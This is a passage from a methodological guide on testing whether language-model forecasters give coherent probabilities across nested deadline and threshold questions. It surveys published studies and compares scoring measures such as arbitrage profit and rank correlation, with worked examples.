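The probabilities for variant 2 and the interval question should add up to the probability for variant 3. The interval question needs the word "first" because large earthquakes can happen more than once. Without it, the question would cover any such earthquake between 2037 and 2047, and the right answer would be 34%, the same as for any other ten years. The parts would then total 67% against 56% for the whole, and a coherent forecaster would seem to be off by 11 points.

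Flat answers are hard to defend here, since nothing suggests that the danger will end in 2032. Three of the five earthquakes came between 1952 and 1964 and two between 2004 and 2011. Someone who believes that they cluster might therefore depart from the steady rate, but would still expect the later decades to add a good deal of risk. The set's weakness is that a model can calculate every answer if it has memorized the number five, so a tester should mix sets like this with political and technological ones for which no formula exists.

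### Fifteen models and one day's stock return

Andrews and Sarkar provide the most thorough evidence on how to put such questions to a model. They chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, which made 100 stock-days. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges with borders at −1, 0 and 1.

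Four ranges yield 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible: the four single ranges, the six pairs and the four groups of three. These include a nested set (a return below −1, below 0 or below 1) and its interval questions and negations. In the basic version of the experiment, the model answered each of the 14 questions in a separate session, to four decimal places. Across all versions, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

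They scored each group of answers by its arbitrage profit, the gain per dollar staked that someone betting against the probabilities could guarantee. A profit of 0.01 means that making the 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by a percentage point or more.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Its average profit was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, and the profit reached a full point on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, about a hundred times as much, so its typical set of answers needed a correction of about 20 points somewhere.

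The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed reliably in accuracy, compared with 101 in coherence. The rankings by accuracy and by coherence still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

That strong correlation comes from questions about next-day stock returns, where knowledge helps forecasters little. Suppose a forecaster ignored the stock and took every probability from the normal curve, giving 16% to each outer range and 34% to each inner one. If returns followed that curve, the forecaster's expected Brier score would be about 0.205, close to the middle of the models' range. A model therefore does well on these questions mainly by avoiding strange probabilities, including incoherent ones. The correlation might be weaker on questions where some forecasters know far more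 than others. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

The study supports the use of interval questions. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions at eight and changed only how the questions were related. Some groups included every part of one larger event, so the parts had to add up to the whole. Other groups spread the same number of parts over different events. Incoherence was higher in the complete groups, by 0.001 when the questions linked two stocks and by 0.002 when they linked two days. These differences are small, but the model tested, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged only 0.002 in the basic version.

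### Separate sessions or one prompt

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but pairing events that merely overlapped or excluded each other made the answers less coherent than asking one question at a time. Grouping questions seems to help only when the prompt includes those that constrain each other most directly.

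Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with questions about real events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios covering nested sets, negations and paraphrases. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When they asked all the questions in a scenario one after another in the same chat, Gemini's violations fell to 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B's to one scenario out of 30.

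These rates count any deviation, even a negation pair that summed to 1.01. The fall within one chat is still convincing because both conditions used the same questions and counting rule. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across chats.

Asking for all the answers in one prompt can make them more coherent without improving the model's judgment. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere, either one position at a time or all positions in one reply. The joint replies formed smoother, more coherent curves but were less faithful to the given information. When warned that the points did not settle the shape of the curve, models that answered one position at a time became appropriately less certain in the ambiguous regions,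 while those that answered jointly reacted much less. Each number in a joint reply has to fit the numbers before it, which can pull later answers away from the evidence. The models in this study answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in models that reason first.

The two ways of asking therefore test different abilities. Separate sessions, which are how most people encounter a model's forecasts, show whether it gives compatible answers to different users. A single prompt shows whether the model can keep its answers consistent when the rule is easy to see, and a model can pass just by putting its numbers in the right order. Separate sessions make the better main test, with a joint version as a supplement. In the joint version, the tester should shuffle the variants, as Andrews and Sarkar did, because a model that sees them in ascending order may simply give ascending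 answers.

Separate sessions must also be truly separate. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, and a tester who uses one has to switch that feature off.

Comparisons between people and models need the same care. Metaculus groups related questions on one page so that forecasters can keep their predictions consistent. Even without such a page, people can remember their earlier answers. The professionals in the cryptocurrency comparison had that advantage over any bot that handled each question from scratch, which may explain some of the gap between 1.02 and 1.24.

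### Headlines, instructions and stray remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also tried adding material to the prompt while keeping the 14 events the same. A table showing how often the last 60 returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Incoherence rose sharply when they added instructions to count the returns in each range, treat the proportions as starting estimates and then apply judgment. This may be because the model had to exercise that judgment afresh in every session and adjusted the estimates by different amounts. Naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

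They then added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of these made the answers significantly less coherent. The two most harmful were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark ending "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Notes about a phone battery at 70% and about the person having drunk coffee that morning also made the answers somewhat less coherent.

The worst of the added details raised incoherence about tenfold. For GPT-OSS-120B, that meant a rise from 0.002 to roughly 0.02, or two percentage points, which is a tenth of Mistral Small 3.2's score without any distraction. Two points would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to buy a stock, but they could matter to a tester checking whether a model distinguishes 18% from 20%.

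A remark can also shift answers without making them incoherent. If mentioning the phone battery raised every answer in a nested set by five points, their order and the gaps between them would stay the same. The earthquake set therefore includes a control that the tester compares directly with variant 2.

Even the introduction to a question affects how coherent the answers are. In the part of the study about several days, GPT-OSS-120B was significantly more coherent about the next day's return when the prompt referred to the next three days than when it referred to the next two, although the questions were the same. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, its average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, nearly four times the next-day figure. Those prompts were also longer and included conditions about the company's survival, so the longer horizon may not have caused the increase. Every word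 outside the deadline or threshold should therefore be identical across variants.

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge two main limits. All their questions concerned stock returns, and results may differ for other subjects. They also tested the prompt changes only on GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied 345,500 of the 365,100 answers, so nobody knows whether the 15 models would keep their ranking if the prompt changed. They chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials. A headline might affect a less coherent model more, or that model's errors might already be so large that a headline would make no visible difference.

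### Repeats, decimal places and reasoning

How often to repeat a question depends on how much the answers vary. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes, so averaging the passes before scoring improved coherence only slightly. More repeats would not have removed the incoherence, because it is a stable feature of how this model answers each question.

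Systems that search the web vary more. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system of that name, shows the Brier score improving sharply as the number of averaged forecasts rose from one to five, and modestly from five to fifteen. A tester can find out how much a system varies by asking it one variant ten times and measuring the spread of the answers. If the standard deviation is three points, the average of five answers has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.9, which is small enough to detect a rise of five points.

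Averaging a model's answers across passes makes it look at least as coherent as its single answers do, and often more so, because random errors cancel. But a user who asks once gets a single answer, so the tester should score each pass separately, as Andrews and Sarkar did in their main analysis, and report the averaged result alongside.

The number of decimal places matters because models tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 in 68% of cases, though only 79% of those answers were correct. Forecasts may cluster less than these ratings of the models' own answers, but the tendency is strong enough to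 plan for.

Rounding cannot create an order violation, because if one probability is no higher than another, it is still no higher after both are rounded in the same way. But rounding can create flat answers, as it probably did for Tetlock's long-range forecasters. A model that answers in multiples of five may give 35% for two variants it would otherwise put at 33% and 37%. Rounding also distorts the comparison of parts with the whole. Each of three numbers rounded to the nearest five points can be off by up to 2.5, so the sum can miss by as much as 7.5 points even if the underlying beliefs are coherent.

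Asking for three or four decimal places keeps the format from forcing the model to round, but it can't make the model's estimate more precise. Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100. But a 0-to-20 scale moves in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse to show small rises across a nested set. It is better to ask for decimals and space the variants well over five points apart.

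Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and the evidence on how this affects forecasts is mixed. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant trend in the accuracy of models' estimates as reasoning effort increased, though accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), an ordinary search agent built on GPT-5.4 forecast markedly worse at low effort on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

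Neither result concerns nested questions, so a tester who cares about the effort setting has to run the test at two levels. Each run should use the same level for every variant. The tester should also count missing answers. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, DeepSeek-Reasoner at low effort used up its allowance on reasoning and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. It tended to answer the easier ones, which made its low-effort results look better than they were.

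### Web access and market prices

A model with web access may find a prediction market on the question it is answering and copy the price. On ForecastBench questions taken from such markets, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.116 for a model without search and 0.103 for the same model when the prompt included the market price. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it.

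Copying market prices can make a model look more or less coherent than it is in a nested-question test. If a market lists all the deadlines and the model copies its prices, the test measures the traders' coherence rather than the model's. If the market covers only one deadline, the model may report the market's 20% for 2030 and its own 15% for 2035. This is an order violation, even though the market and the model may each be coherent. The AIA Forecaster experiments blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. Metaculus gave the bots in its tournament questions without any crowd forecast.

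Turning off web search altogether is simpler, but it may produce a much weaker forecaster. On 64 market questions that closed within days of the forecasts, AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A test without search is cheap and avoids contamination from the web, but its result may not apply to a product that always searches.

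With search on, each session may turn up different articles, so two answers can conflict because they rest on different evidence. Doing the research once and pasting the same results into every session avoids this. Bosse and colleagues separated research from forecasting in this way so that they could add newer models later. The research should cover the whole subject, since material gathered for the 2032 deadline may be of little use for 2077. Shared evidence can still make answers less coherent, as it did in Andrews and Sarkar's study, which used the same headlines for all 14 questions.

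If the model has to do its own searching, the tester should run all the variants within a few hours, before the news changes. Setting the search engine to an earlier date instead is unsafe because later information leaks in, as it does in backtests. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a Gemini model using date-filtered results from two search services scored 0.137 and 0.080, far better than any model or the market scored on live evidence.

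## Scoring answers that are out of order

In *ai forecasting bots incoming*, the post announcing FiveThirtyNine, the Center for AI Safety conceded that the bot's probabilities were "not always completely consistent". How inconsistent they are depends on the measure. The Iran answers of 35%, 30% and 30% for 2030, 2040 and 2050 pass comfortably on some published measures but get nearly the worst possible score on another.

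### Counting reversals and measuring their size

The simplest measure is the share of pairs that are out of order. A nested set of *n* variants has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the three Iran variants form three pairs. The 2030 answer is higher than both later ones, which are equal, so two of the three pairs are out of order. Some testers compare only neighbouring variants, which gives one out of two here. A reported share therefore means little unless the tester says which pairs were compared. *OptimismBench* (2026) uses a share of this kind to compare models.

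The share of pairs that are out of order counts 35% against 30% the same as 90% against 10%. Matta and colleagues measure the size of a reversal as max(0, *p* − *q*), where *p* is the probability of the narrower event and *q* that of the broader one. For the Iran pairs this gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0, with an average of 0.033 and a maximum of 0.05. The maximum is usually the better summary, because adding variants that are in order lowers the average.

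### Comparing ranks

Fluri and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the years and the answers. This is the ordinary correlation between the two lists after each number is replaced by its rank within its list. Tied numbers get the average of the ranks they share. ρ is 1 if the answers rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

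The years have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the Iran answers have ranks 3, 1.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the average rank of 2 leaves −1, 0, 1 for the years and 1, −0.5, −0.5 for the answers. The products add up to −1.5, and the squares add up to 2 and 1.5, so

ρ = −1.5 / √(2 × 1.5) = −0.87,

and the score is 0.93. The textbook shortcut based on squared rank differences assumes that there are no ties, and would wrongly give 0.81.

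Fluri and colleagues called any score above 0.2 a strong violation, but they were scoring forecasts of quantities, not probabilities. They wrote 50 questions about quantities in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, such as the men's 100-metre record and the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest. Ranks make sense there because the answers are in different units, such as seconds and numbers of climbers.

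Probabilities have a common unit, but ranking them discards the size of the differences between them. Answers of 30.1%, 30% and 30% would also score 0.93. Answers of 30%, 30% and 35% are coherent but score 0.07 because of the tie. The 0.2 cut-off is also stricter when there are fewer variants. Swapping two neighbouring answers in an otherwise perfect set adds 0.05 to the score with five variants and 0.25 with three, so the same slip counts as a strong violation only in the shorter set.

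### Betting against prices that move

Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by how much a bettor could earn from it. They treat the forecaster as a market maker whose prices are its probabilities. They assume a logarithmic market maker, who adjusts the price as the bettor trades, because with fixed prices a bettor could repeat a winning trade forever and earn an infinite amount from any inconsistency. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *p* to *r* earns ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative.

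Suppose the narrower event has the higher price, so that *p* > *q*. The bettor's best plan is to move both prices to one value *r* between them. Three things can then happen:

- Both events occur, and the bettor earns ln(*r*/*p*) + ln(*r*/*q*).
- Neither occurs, and the bettor earns ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) + ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)).
- Only the broader event occurs, and the bettor earns ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) + ln(*r*/*q*).

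Both terms in the last line are positive, so that outcome is always the most profitable one and never limits the guarantee. A higher *r* raises the first amount and lowers the second, which means the guarantee is largest where the two are equal. Solving for *r* and substituting it back gives a guaranteed profit of

−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

Paleka and colleagues give this formula for two wordings of the same question. It also applies to a reversed nested pair because the extra outcome, in which only the broader event occurs, doesn't reduce the guarantee.

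For answers of 35% for 2030 and 30% for 2040, the square roots are 0.3240 and 0.6745, and the guaranteed profit is 0.003. The bettor moves both prices to about 32.5% and earns 0.003 if Iran gets its first weapon before 2030 or has none before 2040, and 0.117 if it gets one in the 2030s. Betting on all three deadlines at once raises the guaranteed profit only to 0.004.

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the Iran answers pass. They set the cut-off to match a forecaster whose probabilities of a Republican and a Democratic presidential win add up to 110%. They allowed some tolerance because nobody would discard an election model whose estimate moved from 48% to 50% between runs. For probabilities of about a third, a reversal fails only if it reaches nine or ten percentage points.

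### Treating the answers as noisy estimates

Their second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the reversal with the scatter one might expect from an honest but imprecise forecaster. Imagine one who simulates the future *n* times and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. The variance of that estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of theirs. For a reversed pair, the score is

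*v* = (*p* − *q*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + 0.001),

and for a pair in order it is zero. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are certain.

The cut-off depends on the number of simulations. Paleka and colleagues assume 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, which gives a cut-off of 2.58/√400 = 0.129. The first Iran pair scores 0.05/0.662 = 0.076, or about 1.5 standard deviations, so it passes again. The 2.58 comes from a two-sided 99% interval. Since only one direction counts as a violation here, a one-sided 1% test would use 2.33, which lowers the cut-off to 0.116, and the pair would still pass.

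The 400 simulations are a setting, not an estimate of how noisy any model is. A tester can do better by directly measuring the scatter in a model's repeated answers. If those answers have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a five-point reversal is only 1.2 standard deviations.

### Betting with a limited stake

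Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the stakes instead. The bettor puts a stake *b* on each event, with a negative *b* for a bet against it, and the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1. A stake *b* at price *p* earns *b*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and −*bp* if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is the largest total that the bettor can guarantee. Finding it is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

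For the Iran answers, the bettor needs only two bets of half a unit each, one against a weapon before 2030 at 35% and one for a weapon before 2040 at 30%.

| First weapon | Bet against "before 2030" | Bet on "before 2040" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | −0.325 | +0.350 | +0.025 |
| In the 2030s | +0.175 | +0.350 | +0.525 |
| Later or never | +0.175 | −0.150 | +0.025 |

The guaranteed profit is 0.025 per unit staked, and no other bets guarantee more. Filbry and colleagues would report the whole gap of 0.05, because they stake a full unit on each side when they compare two descriptions of one event. The two conventions differ by a factor of two on any reversed pair, so comparing results across papers requires checking the stakes.

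The profit also equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. Changing the Iran answers to 32.5% each makes them coherent and moves each by 2.5 points. No smaller change is enough, because the answers are 5 points apart and closing that gap requires moving at least one of them by 2.5 points or more.

By de Finetti's result, no set of bets can guarantee a profit against coherent prices. Moving every price by at most 2.5 points changes the cost of one unit of bets by at most 0.025, so the guaranteed profit can't be more than that. Andrews and Sarkar use a minimax theorem to prove the other half of the equality, that the bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the full distance.

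For a nested set with no other questions, the profit is half the largest reversal, and a tester can work it out by hand. The linear program is useful when the set also has interval questions. Suppose the bot had also given 10% to the first weapon arriving in the 2030s. The parts would then add up to 45%, while the whole has only 30%. The smallest repair changes three answers by five points each to remove the 15-point discrepancy, and the profit doubles to 0.05.

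Adding a question can't lower this profit, because the bettor can ignore it. A model tested on sets of ten questions will therefore tend to look less coherent than one tested on sets of five. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions.

The meaning of distance depends on how one limits the stakes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) limits each stake separately, which gives the average change needed instead of the largest. By this measure, the smallest repair is to lower 35% to 30% and leave the other answers alone, an average change of 0.05/3, or about 0.017, per answer.

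### Why the measures disagree

The table below adds an invented second set of answers, 70%, 30% and 75%, for the same three deadlines.

| Measure | 35%, 30%, 30% | 70%, 30%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs out of order | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Largest reversal | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Rank score (strong violation above 0.2) | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic profit, first pair (fails at 0.01) | 0.003 | 0.174 |
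| Frequentist score, first pair (fails above 0.129) | 0.076 | 0.62 |
| Linear-programming profit | 0.025 | 0.20 |

The share and the rank score rate the Iran answers as worse because they record only which number is higher. The other measures rate the second set as far worse because they also count the size of a reversal, and that set has one of 40 points. For probabilities, it makes more sense to count the size. A rank score of 0.93 would suggest that the forecaster had the order backwards, when the bot's only error was one answer that was five points too high relative to the rest.

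The measures that take account of size give conflicting results when probabilities are small. If a model gives 4% to a narrower event and 1% to a broader one, the linear-programming profit is 0.015, less than for the Iran pair. But the logarithmic profit is just over 0.01 and the frequentist score is 0.135, so this pair fails both of the tests that the Iran pair passed. Paleka and colleagues think this is correct, and object to linear measures because they treat 99% and 89% the same as 50% and 40%, even though moving from 89% to 99% cuts the chance that the event won't happen from 11% to 1%.

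The right measure depends on what the forecasts are for. An insurer pricing rare disasters should use the logarithmic measure, because the difference between a 1% and a 4% risk matters a great deal to it. If someone will stake the same modest sum at any probability, a three-point difference matters equally anywhere on the scale, which favours the linear measure. Readers can also understand the linear measure without a formula.

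The largest reversal in percentage points is a good main score for an ordinary nested-question test. If the set also includes interval questions, the linear-programming profit is a good main score for the full set. The share of pairs out of order is worth reporting too, mostly because so many other studies use it. The rank score is best used only for quantities.

### Separating reversals from noise

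Some reversals come only from random variation in a model's answers, and the tester can estimate how many by repeating the same question verbatim. As a control for a test that asked each question in four wordings, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same wording four times. Only 6% of the control sets had answers more than 0.2 apart, compared with about 30% of the paraphrased sets, so randomness could account for at most about a fifth of the strong violations. Kato cites a similar comparison for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. On average, its answers to a question and the question's negation added up to 0.064 more or less than 1, about five times the variation between repeated calls.

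This can be adapted to deadlines by asking one variant as many times as the nested set has variants, assigning the deadlines to the answers at random, and scoring them as a real set. A variant near 50% works well because answers usually have more room to vary there. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of three points, the average reversal between two identical questions is 1.7 points, and about one pair in eight shows a reversal of five points or more. A single run of the Iran questions therefore can't rule out noise. If the standard deviation were one point, a five-point reversal would almost never happen by chance.

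This baseline allows more reversals than a coherent forecaster would typically produce on a real nested set, where the forecaster's typical answers rise and noise is less likely to reverse them than when the questions are identical. A model can therefore be coherent without beating the baseline, but not if it does clearly worse. The share of pairs out of order doesn't work well as a baseline measure, because identical questions put about half of all untied pairs out of order however small the noise is.

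Fluri and colleagues compared the medians of a model's repeated answers, a compromise between requiring whole ranges to stay in order and accepting any answers whose ranges could contain a properly ordered sequence. They reject the second rule as too lenient. Suppose a model's forecasts of the 100-metre record run from 9.50 to 9.55 seconds for 2025 and from 9.45 to 9.58 for 2030. The lenient rule would accept these forecasts because a falling line fits through both ranges, even though the upper end has risen and a record cannot get slower.

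Averaging repeated answers cannot raise the linear-programming profit above the average profit of the separate passes. The best bets against the averaged answers guarantee a profit equal to the average of what the same bets would guarantee against each pass, and the best bets for each pass would do at least as well. For example, if one pass gives 35% and 30% for the two deadlines and another gives 28% and 33%, the profits are 0.025 and 0, an average of 0.0125. The averaged answers are 31.5% for both deadlines, which allows no profit.

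The share of pairs out of order has no such guarantee. If one pass gives 35% and 30% and two others each give 30% and 31%, only one pass in three is out of order, but the averages, 31.7% and 30.7%, are also out of order.

Averaging across subjects raises a different problem, because the size of a reversal is never negative and so noise always pushes its average up. The tester can avoid this by averaging the plain difference *p* − *q*, negative values included. Kato shows that this average can reveal miscalibration even without outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated on both the shorter and the longer deadlines, its average answer for each must match how often those events happen, and events can't happen more often by the shorter deadlines than by the longer ones. So if the average answer is reliably higher for the shorter deadlines, the forecaster must be miscalibrated on at least one of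 the two groups.

Individual reversals don't show this. A forecaster who knows whether each short-deadline event will happen could answer 0% or 100% accordingly, but give every long-deadline event its base rate of 60%. If half of the short-deadline events happen, half of the forecaster's pairs are out of order, yet it is perfectly calibrated on both kinds of question. The plain average is a demanding standard of proof, though, because rises on some subjects can cancel out reversals on others, and few models that respond to deadlines at all would fail it.

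Rounding to a step of size *h* moves each answer by at most *h*/2, so it can add at most *h*/2 to the linear-programming profit. This limit is 0.00005 for Andrews and Sarkar's four decimal places and 0.025, exactly the Iran score, for answers in multiples of five percentage points.

Rounding alone cannot put answers out of order, so if the rounded answers are reversed, the underlying estimates were too. But rounding to the nearest 5% can make a tiny reversal look large, turning estimates of 32.6% and 32.4% into 35% and 30%. It can also hide a real reversal, since 32% and 28% both become 30%. The tester should score the answers exactly as the model gave them, but treat a reversal of one rounding step as possibly much smaller than it looks.

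### How many nested sets a comparison needs

Two models should answer the same nested sets, so that the tester can subtract one model's score from the other's within each set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors. If the differences have a standard deviation *s*, the number of sets needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level is about

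7.85 × *s*² / δ².

Suppose the linear-programming profit varies between sets with a standard deviation of 0.03 for each model, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Then *s*, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a set, is also 0.03. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes about 71 sets, and detecting 0.005 takes about 280. If the models answered different sets, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 140 sets per model. A pilot run of twenty or thirty sets is enough to estimate *s* roughly.

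Comparing shares takes more data than comparing sizes because a yes-or-no result carries less information. Distinguishing a model that fails 30% of sets from one that fails 20% requires about 290 sets per model if the results are independent. In *OptimismBench*, the five models' shares of reversed pairs in English ranged from 27.8% to 33.3%, a gap of four pairs out of 72. Establishing a difference that small would take more than a thousand independent pairs, so these results don't justify ranking the models. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes a calculator for such problems.

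Pairs from the same nested set are not independent. If the first of five answers is much too high, that answer alone can put four pairs out of order. Fifty sets of five variants contain 500 pairs, and at a violation rate of 20%, treating those pairs as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If pairs in the same set have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 3.4 points.

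The remedy is to treat each whole set as one unit. The tester draws sets at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the models, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Andrews and Sarkar resampled by date, because stocks on the same day share that day's news. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the same approach for paraphrases and adds the check of running the comparison on two samples from a single model. If the procedure often finds a difference there, its error bars are too small.

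Detecting large differences takes far fewer sets, and fifty dates were enough for Andrews and Sarkar to separate nearly all of their 15 models. But 15 models make 105 pairs, and if all the models were equally coherent, about five of those comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level. A tester who compares many models should correct for every comparison made, not just the interesting ones.

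### Flat answers

The main weakness of these measures is that flat answers get a perfect score on nearly all of them, and more data doesn't fix this. The exception is the rank score, which is undefined for flat answers because identical answers have no ranking to correlate with the years. Software typically returns a missing value in this case, and a tester who drops missing values removes the flattest answers from the test, possibly without noticing.

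Nearly flat answers get most of the same benefit because they have little room to break the order rule. Matta and colleagues found that this is the only reason confidence scores close to certainty seldom break it. If every answer lies between 97% and 100%, no reversal can be larger than three points.

A model might answer 18%, 34%, 56%, 55% and 87% for the five earthquake deadlines. These answers follow the risk closely over fifty years, except that the fourth is one point lower than the third. A model that answers 40% all five times still ranks above it on every measure that can score both.

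## Telling informative answers from templated ones

A model that answers 40% to every deadline can outrank one whose answers follow the risk, so the tester also has to measure how much the answers change and find out why. An answer is informative if the stated probability depends on the question's content in the way a belief about it would, and templated if it comes from habit or from the question's form. The simplest template gives the same answer every time, but some templates produce answers that rise with each later deadline.

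### How far the answers move

Percentage points understate movement near 0% and 100%, which is also why Paleka and colleagues object to linear measures of incoherence. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is a better scale because it stretches out both ends of the probability range. For deadlines, the cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − *p*), is better still.

Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet always has the same risk λ of happening per month. The chance that it doesn't happen within *t* months is e^(−λ*t*), so the probability that it does is *p* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which rearranges to −ln(1 − *p*) = λ*t*. This quantity is the cumulative hazard, the total risk built up by the deadline. Doubling the horizon doubles it, whatever the starting probability.

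For the superforecasters' answers about Assad, the cumulative hazard is −ln(0.85) = 0.1625 at three months and −ln(0.76) = 0.2744 at six, a ratio of 1.69. The other forecasters' answers give 0.5108 and 0.5276, a ratio of 1.03.

| | Three months | Six months | Change in log-odds | Ratio of cumulative hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 0.58 | 1.69 |
| Other forecasters | 40% | 41% | 0.04 | 1.03 |
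| Constant risk, starting at 15% | 15% | 28% | 0.78 | 2 |
| Constant risk, starting at 40% | 40% | 64% | 0.98 | 2 |

The superforecasters' figures imply an 11% chance that the regime would fall in months four to six if it survived the first three, compared with 2% for the other forecasters.

As the last two rows of the table show, the change in log-odds under a constant risk depends on the starting point. The hazard ratio doesn't, so it suits deadlines better. Log-odds are more useful for thresholds, where nothing builds up over time, but there is no standard change to compare against, because how much less likely a film is to score 95% than 90% depends on the film.

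If the horizons are unevenly spaced, the tester can divide the logarithm of the hazard ratio by the logarithm of the horizon ratio. A constant risk then gives 1 and flat answers give 0. The superforecasters score 0.76 and the others score 0.05.

Both scales become unreliable near 0% and 100%. An answer of 100% has an infinite cumulative hazard. If a model answers in whole percentages, moving from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of 2, which indicates constant risk, and staying at 1% gives a ratio of 1, which indicates no response at all. A single rounding step can therefore change the result from one to the other.

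Answers at the ends of the scale can also hide the effect of new evidence. A model that already says 100% can't go higher when it reads supporting evidence, so nobody can tell whether the evidence affected it. Jhang (2026) encountered this problem in *Hearsay or Fact?*, which measures how models revise a probability after reading one more sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so after a sentence about a water festival nearby. Across 15 model setups, the probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in every setup, but in some it also reduced the movement, by as much as 14 points. Jhang makes no claim about whether the models moved far enough, because the data specify only the right direction.

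### Why constant risk is only a yardstick

A ratio below 2 can be reasonable. For example, a forecaster might think a regime is equally likely to be brittle, with a 75% chance of falling in any three months, or solid, with a 5% chance. The three-month answer should then be 40%. Over six months the two chances rise to 94% and 10%, so the answer should be 52%, and the hazard ratio is 1.43.

The risk is constant in each of the forecaster's two scenarios, but the ratio falls below 2 because a regime that survives three months is more likely to be a stable one. The ratio should also be below 2 for anyone else who is unsure how large a constant risk is, which includes nearly every honest forecaster of politics.

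The same arithmetic applies to averages over people. If half of a group believed the regime was brittle and half believed it was solid, the group's average answers would be 40% and 52%, even if every member followed the constant-risk formula exactly. So we can't conclude from the superforecasters' 1.69 that any of them adjusted too little. The other forecasters' 1.03 is much harder to explain this way.

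Ratios above 2 are reasonable when an event needs preparation. A crewed landing on Mars is very unlikely in the next two years but could be much more than twice as likely in the next four. Before seeing the answers, a tester should be able to say whether a subject's ratio should be above or below 2. Ratios close to 1 on many unrelated subjects are the warning sign of templated answers.

### What else could produce the answers

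Even a sensible ratio on one subject has several possible explanations. The table lists six, with the pattern each produces and a way to test for it.

| Source of the answers | Pattern in one nested set | What to change, and what happens |
|---|---|---|
| One favourite number | Flat | Change the subject: the number stays |
| Noise around a number | No stable order | Repeat the questions: the order changes |
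| A number copied from the question | Follows the digits | Ask about the same event with other digits: the answer moves |
| A jump at a familiar round horizon | Flat, then a step, then flat | Move the relevant date: the step stays put |
| One estimate extended by a formula | A smooth rise | Change the subject: the level changes, the shape doesn't |
| A belief about the subject | Depends on the subject | Change the subject: level and shape both change |

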